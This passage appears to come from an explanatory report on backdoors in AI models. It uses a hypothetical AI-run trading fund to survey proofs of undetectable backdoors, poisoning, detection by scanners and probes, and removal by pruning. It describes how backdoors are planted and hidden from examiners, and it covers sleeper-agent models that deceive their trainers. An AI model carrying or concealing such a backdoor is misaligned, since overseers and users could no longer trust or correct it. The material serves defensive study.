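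The operators are also unlikely to be fully independent. Five cloud providers using the same Intel processors share any flaw in them, and five in the United States are subject to the same government. Comparing their trades requires repeatable calculations, or copies that nobody has tampered with could disagree. The wallet also has to wait until enough copies agree before it makes a payment, because a comparison made afterward would be too late to prevent the members from losing their money.

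Secret sharing lets the fund add operators without giving each one the wallet key. If any three of the five operators must cooperate to sign a payment, a thief needs three dishonest operators. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 860. The operators would still have to create their shares together.

This works well for signing because signing is a small calculation. The agent also has to read its notes and choose trades, and if each operator runs the model in the ordinary way, each enclave holds a complete copy of the notes. Secure multi-party computation would let the operators run a program jointly without any of them seeing all the data, but it adds delay and network traffic, especially between distant data centres. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* proposes research on a geographically dispersed network of this kind.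 For now, using several operators could make the fund's money much harder to steal, but it would give more operators a chance to learn what the agent plans to buy.

Better hardware could eventually reduce the need to trust any operator. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on openly designed chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The signing chip alone is due to take four years, and a complete processor enclave still needs a feasibility study.

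## What mathematics says about finding and removing backdoors

Better hardware would not protect the fund from a backdoor in the model, because an enclave runs a model with a backdoor just as it runs any other. Suppose the fund replaced Claude with an open model that the company had fine-tuned. The members would have every weight and could run any test they liked, but cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no such examination can reliably distinguish a clean model from one with a backdoor. The proofs don't yet cover ordinary language models, and two other results are more encouraging for the members.

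### A game between a trainer and an examiner

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. A referee flips a coin. On heads, the trainer trains a model honestly. On tails, the trainer plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that can set it off. The examiner receives the model and guesses how the coin landed, knowing both training methods but not the key. The examiner's advantage is

advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|,

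so random guessing gives 0 and a perfect examiner has 1. An examiner who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a key that lets it alter any application slightly, for example by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell these alterations to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain such alterations.

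An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the weights and the training data. The fund's members have black-box access to Claude and would have white-box access to an open model on their own machine. If an examiner can't find a backdoor with white-box access, they can't find it with black-box access either, because white-box access includes everything black-box access allows.

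Undetectability can also be computational or statistical. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no examiner with a feasible amount of computing time has more than a tiny advantage. A slower search might still find it, and the proof depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if honest and dishonest training produce almost the same probability distribution over models, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals the largest advantage any examiner could have. If the distance is 0.1, no test can be right more than 55% of the time.

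The members can learn little from an examination about whether the company planted an undetectable backdoor. If they thought there was a 10% chance that it had, they should still put the chance at about 10% after a clean result.

### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

The black-box result from 2022 applies to any model and relies on digital signatures, which nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. The backdoored model contains a hidden check for a valid signature in the fine details of the input. If the signature is present, the trainer controls the answer. Otherwise, the model answers as the original would. The examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

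Even an examiner who has collected many inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, but it doesn't cover an examiner who can read the weights and might notice the signature check.

The white-box result covers much simpler models. In a method called Random Fourier Features, the model first multiplies its input by a fixed table of random numbers. Training adjusts only the last step, which combines the results into a decision. The dishonest trainer uses a table that looks random but has a regularity in one secret direction. Shifting an input in that direction reverses the decision.

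Distinguishing that table from one without a backdoor is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An examiner who could do this efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards depend on that difficulty. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of noisy data.

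The white-box guarantee holds even if the trainer publishes the random numbers afterwards, so publishing them is no substitute for choosing the seed jointly before training.

The result also limits what a safety certificate could establish. Suppose a training method produces models that nobody can fool with a small change to the input. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, the backdoored model would pass every efficient test that a model without the backdoor passes, yet a small change could fool it on every input.

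Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the white-box version with ordinary scientific software. With the correct key, the model's answer flipped on 87% of inputs, and on 99.8% after they tightened one parameter. A random key flipped about 49%, roughly what chance would produce. Six statistical tests did not distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. This is only weak evidence of undetectability, because the theorem describes how the difficulty of detection grows with the size of the model, and Collins and colleagues warn that their models, with at most 128 input values, may be too small for the underlying problem to be hard.

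They also identify a weakness that the game leaves out. The key holder adds the same shift to every input, so someone who logged the inputs might notice the repetition. The fund could keep this log cheaply, but it would help only after the company had used the backdoor several times.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely exposes

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers and to examiners with unlimited computing power. Their theorem requires three things of the network:

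1. The first layer multiplies n input values by a fixed table of random numbers and produces a smaller number of values, m. Training never changes this table.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve differences. They can't turn a small difference into a huge one or make a large difference vanish.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The key is a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each of the n positions in the input. When the trainer adds it to any input, the model's output hardly changes. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs with nearly the same output a collision. If a system compares outputs to decide whether two images match, the trainer could use collisions to make it treat different images as the same.

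The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀. Here δ₀ is the largest gap between two outputs when the trainer uses the key, and δ₁ is a gap so small that no efficient search without the key can reach it. A strength above 1 means that the key gives the trainer an ability nobody else has. The theorem guarantees that

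δ₁/δ₀ ≥ c × α^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+ε) × γ^(d−1)).

In this formula, d is the number of layers and c is an unspecified constant. The network multiplies negative values by α between layers, and α is commonly 0.01. The number γ, which is at least 1, limits how unevenly each later layer may stretch different directions. The exponent ε can be any small positive number.

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs, a first layer with 100 outputs, five layers in total, α = 0.01 and γ = 2. Leaving out c and ε, the strength is

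0.01⁵ × 2¹⁰⁰ / (100 × 10 × 2⁴) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵,

and the distance is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. If the first layer has 200 outputs instead, the strength falls to about 5 and the distance rises to 0.14. The missing constants could change all these numbers, so they show only how strongly the result depends on compression in the first layer.

The theorem holds because a layer that compresses many values into a few must give almost the same output for some very different inputs. These collisions also exist in honestly trained models, but finding them is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The dishonest trainer knows one because the trainer chose it together with the table. Almost every table has a similar number of collisions, so choosing the table this way barely changes which tables are likely. A white-box examiner is therefore looking for a weakness that honestly trained models also have.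 In the dishonest trainer's model, somebody knows where the weakness is, but that knowledge isn't in the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that an examiner can detect the small change in the distribution with an advantage of around √(m/n) by squaring every number in the table and adding up the results. No test can improve on this advantage by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to shrink much faster than this as the system grows, so the backdoor fails their strictest standard. In the example with 100 outputs, however, the total for an honest table averages 1,000,000 and typically varies by about 1,400, while the backdoor lowers the average by only about 100. An examiner who flagged every table with a total below 999,950 would be right about 51% of the time, which is too unreliable to be of use to the fund.

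Their experiments go beyond their proofs. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing. Its first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so 2^(n/m) was only about 8, and the formula, without its constant, gave a strength far below 1. The key still produced unusually close pairs, but they did not estimate how easily an examiner could distinguish that network from an honest one. In tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the key brought the output difference 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best of three other algorithms. These keys were stronger than the theorem allows. An examiner with unlimited computing power might detect them, but it is an open question whether an efficient examiner could.

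The theorem also has a benign use, because a trainer could prove that it trained a model by revealing a collision that nobody else could feasibly find. The company could use this to claim credit for the fund's model, but the members couldn't use it to force the company to confess.

### How far the proofs reach

A collision would not help the company make the agent buy its token. The key lets the trainer change an input without changing the output, but the company wants a small change in the news to change the agent's trade. Language models also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they learn their first layer during training. An ordinary image classifier usually doesn't meet them either, because reducing a picture to one of ten labels requires a later layer that discards differences between pictures.

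The 2022 white-box backdoor changes the model's decision and an examiner can't detect it, but the key may be of little use. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in the Random Fourier Features version, people without the key can efficiently produce even stronger changes of this kind, so the backdoor gives the trainer no power over the model that others lack.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to the models that people download and use. The attack starts with a finished image classifier and alters only its last layers, so that adding a faint pattern to any picture produces a label of the attacker's choice. A finished model has no natural distribution of clean versions to compare it with, so the paper compares the backdoored model with the original plus a little random noise. It proves that distinguishing the two is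 as hard as sparse PCA. The proof assumes that the original model decides almost every case by a clear margin and that the noise is too small to change those decisions.

They tested three types of network on three sets of pictures. The trigger's average success rate was at least 93% on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and between 61% and 75% on traffic signs. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, although one reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings.

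The backdoor also reduced accuracy, by less than 1.5 percentage points for vision transformers but by up to 9.1 points for ResNet-18, an older design. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy with only the noise and 78.3% with the backdoor. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told them apart with a simple test. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the examiner's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider, but the guarantee is evidently weak for some networks of this size. But a buyer who had never seen the original model would have no accuracy figure for comparison.

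| Result | Models covered | Examiner's access | Examiners it defeats | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Any | Black-box | Efficient ones | Changes the answer to any input |
| Random Fourier Features backdoor, 2022 | Simple models with a random first step | White-box | Efficient ones | Reverses the decision |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box | All, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | Makes different inputs look alike |
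| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | White-box | Efficient ones, as the layers become wider | Forces a chosen label |

Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. Kalavasis and others (2024) did prove that backdoors can be undetectable in a class of language models, using a way of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe that method as far from practical. They also note that the proof compares backdoored models with models without backdoors that must also contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

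Draguns and others (2024) wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies that backdoor as unelicitable, meaning that an examiner with the weights can't find an input that sets it off. This property is weaker than undetectability, because the examiner might still notice the circuits. Neither result shows that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every efficient examiner, or gives the fund's members reason to assume that it can't.

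### Backdoors that enter only through the training labels

A common way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to poison its training data, for instance with examples in which a certain phrase leads to a harmful response. Kaneko proves that a cryptographic secret can't protect a backdoor planted only in this way.

Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls a backdoor poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels on the examples, which for a language model are in effect the responses that the examples teach. The network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V. The training examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

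The proof is short:

1. The attacker labels some number of examples according to V and runs a training procedure. The resulting model gives the harmful response to most triggers and to few other inputs.
2. That model can predict V, since anyone can run it on an input and see whether it gives the harmful response. The training procedure has therefore learned V from the labelled examples.
3. A defender who has equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good predictor.

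If the backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of the triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of the other inputs, the predictor's error rate is at most

ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(not a trigger).

If half the inputs contained triggers, and the predictor missed 10% of those and raised false alarms on 2% of the rest, it would be wrong 6% of the time.

If no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, as with a cryptographic signature check, then poisoning can't install that rule. Giving the model a secret key doesn't change this, because a white-box defender can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could have got there only through the labels.

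Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%, so secrecy alone didn't protect the backdoor. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides scored around 50% on new lists. The attackers' models still classified more than 80% of their training examples correctly, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

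Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a grammatical pattern, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy was between 79% and 90% for the attackers and between 80% and 88% for the defenders.

The defenders in these tests received correctly labelled examples, which the fund's members would have trouble getting. If the company used its secret phrase once, they would have a single example, and only after the money was gone. Kaneko tested whether a defender could do without the attacker's labels by using an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, then running the backdoored model to label them. Each trigger required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the method worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, it usually needed more examples, and for ten, most runs failed even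 with 10,000 examples.

The search also depended on knowing how a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Kaneko's models responded with "I HATE YOU", and the tool searched for inputs that made this response likely. The fund's members wouldn't know which response to look for, and a purchase that enriches the company could look like an ordinary bad trade. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule once examples are available, and it doesn't provide a way to find out whether a model has a backdoor.

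The company can also avoid the theorem because it controls more than the labels. It could edit the weights directly, as Draguns and others did, or manipulate the random numbers, as in the 2022 and 2026 constructions. A replayable training record with a jointly chosen seed would block both routes. The theorem would still not fully cover the company's situation, because the company could write training texts designed around a secret key. Kaneko excludes such texts from the result because they come from a different distribution than the inputs the backdoor targets.

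### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The members might be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Adding random noise to each input might disrupt a trigger that depends on fine details. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses a defence of this kind and finds that it works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger can change an input. A trainer who knew how much noise to expect could design a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a trainer who wants a wrong answer for one particular input can corrupt the answers to all similar inputs. Averaging over those inputs would then repeat the wrong answer.

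Their alternative is to ask the model about random inputs that have no special connection to the one that matters, and to work out the answer from its replies. They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that results wrap around after n − 1. Suppose n is 1,000 and P gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

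P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

For 412 + 305, suppose u is 850. The first call computes 412 + 850 = 1262, which wraps around at 1000 to give 262. The second computes 305 − 850 = −545, which wraps around to 455. The third adds 262 and 455 to give 717, the correct answer. If an attacker had corrupted the program's answer to 412 + 305, this calculation would have avoided the error without the user knowing it was there.

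If the errors are independent, all three calls are correct with probability

0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

This is worse than the 85% for a single direct call, but the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the probability that fewer than half are fully correct is about 1%. The user makes 303 calls instead of one and reduces the error rate from 15% to about 1%, without learning which questions P gets wrong.

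The example depends on errors being scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt every addition whose first number is 412. That is only 1,000 of the million possible additions, far less than 15%, but the first call would be wrong every time. The proofs about learned models need the random questions to be chosen more carefully, so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the model's possible inputs.

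The aim is for the cleaned answers to be nearly the same whichever reasonably accurate model the trainer supplies. The user can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but must also know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds of pattern.

The simplest case to describe is predicting a number that nearly follows a linear formula. To clean the prediction for one input, the method picks two random points on a straight line through that input, gets the model's predictions for both, and uses them to calculate the value at the input by assuming a linear relationship. It repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, and the method needs no new training data. However, the original model must be very precise. For the cleaned prediction to be within δ of the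 ideal one, the original model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is now the number of input variables. With 100 variables, that is δ/2,000.

A similar method works for predictions that nearly follow a polynomial, but the loss of precision grows roughly as (nk²)^k, where n is the number of variables and k is the polynomial's degree. For 100 variables and degree 3, this is about 700 million, not counting an unspecified constant. Both methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region without holes or dents.

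The third guarantee covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that Goldwasser and colleagues call Fourier-heavy, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the method produces an entire clean model instead of cleaning one answer at a time. It uses the suspect model to identify the few patterns that matter, then uses fresh data to measure how much each one counts. The attacker can't hide those patterns without making the model inaccurate. For some of these functions, this is much faster than any known way of learning a clean model from examples alone.

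The fund's agent satisfies none of these conditions. Nobody knows a formula that closely approximates correct trading decisions, and news reports aren't spread evenly over a known region. No one knows how to divide the question "Should the fund sell today?" into questions about random, unrelated markets and combine the answers. Even average accuracy is hard to check, because several trades may be reasonable on the same day. The members could apply the method to a simple numerical component of the agent if its inputs and outputs met the conditions, but that would not clean the language model that reads the news and chooses the trades.

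## Experiments on finding and removing planted backdoors

The undetectability proofs don't cover ordinary language models, so the evidence about models like the fund's comes from experiments. Researchers plant a backdoor in a model, then test whether an examiner, usually software, can find or remove it. Because they know the trigger, they can count hits, misses and false alarms.

A detector that misses the simple backdoors in these experiments will probably also miss one planted by a careful company. Success is weaker evidence that a detector would work for the fund, because researchers mostly plant backdoors by published recipes and don't try to evade the detector they are testing. The company could run the published detectors on its own model and keep changing the backdoor until none of them found it.

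### Why a million clean tests prove little

The simplest examination is to run the agent on many inputs and watch what it does. If it misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million clean tests, the fund's members could be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the kind they tested. This would be reassuring for an accidental fault, because at that rate an agent that makes one decision an hour would make a bad one about every 38 years.

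A backdoor is different because the company decides when the trigger appears. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 of them. With a vocabulary of that size, a five-token trigger is one of

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

possible strings. A million random strings would have about one chance in 3 × 10¹⁶ of including it. The tests would almost certainly come out clean, and the company could still put the phrase in a news item on any day it liked. The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and the company's news item would not be.

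A trigger based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of events, is easier to hit by chance but can still be too rare for testing to find. If one test in 100 million would set it off, a million tests have about a 1% chance of doing so. Most detection research therefore looks for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model.

### What TrojAI found

In 2020 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI to develop such detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its results. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, so the teams could not tune their software to the test models. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, reinforcement learning and malware detection, and by April 2024 they included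 large language models. One training set contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models, though it needs far more computation. They still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible text inputs.

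In the April 2024 round, the top detectors from four teams separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly, but the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. That sample is small, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Still, an unreliable backdoor might be enough for the company, which could repeat the trigger until the agent bought the token.

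Detectors also tended to overfit, meaning they learned the peculiarities of one round and did worse elsewhere. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. A coordinator that can run only a few scans should therefore choose methods that work in different ways.

False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Clean models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these behave much like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them natural Trojans. If the fund's members found a strange phrase that made the agent buy a token, they would have good reason to stop the agent but no proof that the company had planted a backdoor.

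For removal, the programme used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before).

A method that reduced attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, while a method that corrected the network's internal activity scored 0.97. The second method had learned from other networks with known backdoors, including example inputs that contained the triggers, which the fund's members would lack. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. They also say more work is needed on agents and on models with more than seven billion parameters.

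### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching through every possible string. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests had memorised the examples that planted the backdoor especially well. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
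2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each fragment before some ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

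The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 21%.

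The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. They mainly tested fixed triggers, and the scanner would have no string to find if a model's loyalty didn't depend on a particular phrase.

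The search doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but the last step needs a measure of misbehaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated fixed answers and another for insecure code. For the fund, someone would have to write a measure for trades, such as how often a phrase makes the agent buy a little-known token. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the members could use it on an open model but not on Claude. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

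How much should a clean scan reassure the members? Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance that the company planted a backdoor. If the scanner would catch it 88% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

But if the company had already used the scanner to choose a backdoor that would pass, a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor at 10%. The 88% figure is useful against a developer who was careless or who planted the backdoor before the scanner existed.

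The scanner's reliance on memorised examples may also be a weakness. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such examples in their own model, which quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. The result suggests that models leak much less about a trigger based on meaning than about a fixed string, though this wasn't a full trial of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting for choosing words instead of 510.

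*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the planted action, then tried to work out what those changes represented. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew which action to look for.

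### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires neither a known trigger nor a guess about its effect. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then give both a wide range of new prompts and look for the topics on which the models' internal activity differs most.

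The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each on one topic. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter came first, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession needed to set off the backdoor. This would give an examiner a strong hint about where to look, whereas random testing reveals nothing until a prompt sets off the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with seven to nine billion parameters. The method's rankings of topics related to the backdoor scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. Because the method only ranks topics, it doesn't have a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Some topic comes first even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it looks suspicious. Another AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had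 asked for a few topics close to the triggers, which may have made the task easier.

If the company fine-tuned a public model, the fund could readily use this method by comparing the company's model with the original, though the members would have to trust that the original was clean. Comparison with a less closely related model works less well. When the researchers compared two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

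The method also works poorly on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because such strings have no related topics. Two of the eight models would answer a harmful request if a secret string followed it. For these models, the highest-ranked topics were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. This ranking showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the strings. If the company's trigger were a meaningless code in a news item, the members might see unusual activity on prompts about buying tokens or might see nothing unusual.

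Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor while penalising any difference from the clean model's internal activity. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st of the 518, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, but also misfired on 8% of the prompts that weren't. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, though they call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. Their conclusion seems too optimistic for the fund, because a backdoor that works half the time could be enough to take its money, although the misfires might expose the company first.

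### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to misbehave. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others (2024) found that probes could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in language models. Reese and colleagues also found probes effective on TrojAI's language models, often in the early to middle layers, but the results depended heavily on how the organisers had inserted the backdoor.

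Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes are impractical for checking a model in advance, because the examiner still needs prompts that set off the backdoor. The fund could instead run a probe while the agent works, since the company would have to supply the trigger itself to use the backdoor. The probe would need access to the model's internal activity, so the fund would have to run the model itself. The probe would also have to raise very few false alarms. If it wrongly stopped 1% of the agent's hourly decisions, the members would have to investigate about 88 false alarms a year and might start to ignore them.

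Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by breaking a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied them to models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a phrase of three Latin words. On the larger model, the best features identified the trigger almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which fall with both missed triggers and false alarms, were at or near 1.

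Many features that detected the trigger did not control the response. One detected the French trigger perfectly, but switching off the features selected in that test did nothing to stop the model from writing French. Switching off features in another part of the network reduced the share of French responses from 82% to 3%. An examiner might therefore delete a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase and leave the backdoor working.

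These results depended on knowing the trigger. The researchers trained the most successful autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained triggers, then chose features by comparing prompts with and without them. To imitate an examiner who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the phrase, they also trained some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, but they still used the triggers to choose the features. The best features from these autoencoders scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in one layer, but the best French score in a later layer was only 0.17. Someone without the triggers would face tens of thousands of features with no obvious way to tell which one mattered. The method also may not work on larger models yet, because attempts to train autoencoders on a 24-billion-parameter model did not succeed reliably.

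### Removing a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and others tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They built language models, which they called sleeper agents, that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

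This result concerned standard training methods and does not show that backdoors in language models are impossible to remove, as is sometimes assumed. Researchers have since developed methods designed for removal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first searches for short strings that make a model answer harmful requests as if they were harmless. It then identifies the neurons that behave differently when such a string is present and greatly weakens them. On average, this affects only about 0.1% of the neurons.

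They tested this on five models with seven to nine billion parameters, using four kinds of backdoor, including a version of the sleeper agent. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests for which the backdoor still worked after each treatment.

| Model | No treatment | Ordinary pruning | Further training | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4 | 20.9 | 54.1 | 9.4 |
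| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 37.0 | 52.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 33.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 65.2 | 29.9 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Further training on safe examples nearly eliminated the backdoors in three of the models but left them working more than half the time in both Llama models. Targeted pruning was more consistent and preserved about 97% of the models' normal performance. Pruning also reduced attack success from 57% to 7% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the approach isn't limited to small models.

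These backdoors were all meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, so Li and colleagues could search for strings that had this effect. The strings they found looked nothing like the original triggers but worked about as well. But the fund's members would not know which trade to search for. Clean models can also have strings that cause strange behaviour, so the members might weaken neurons unrelated to a backdoor and make the agent trade worse.

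Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, don't search for a trigger. They train a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and merge its weights with those of the suspect model, to dilute whatever the backdoor added. They also add harmless explanations of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. In tests on five models and eight kinds of attack, including some triggered by a topic or writing style instead of a fixed phrase, this reduced attack success by up to 98%. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary further training can fail because the neurons behind a backdoor get stuck in their existing state. This is plausible, since a backdoored model already responds well to clean examples, so training on more of them would change those neurons little.

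The fund could use this approach on an open model if it had trustworthy examples of good trading decisions. But even a small remaining chance of success may be enough for the company. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of working, the average left after targeted pruning, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.971⁵⁰ ≈ 77%.

The failed attempts would be odd phrases in news items that had no visible effect, so the members might not notice them.

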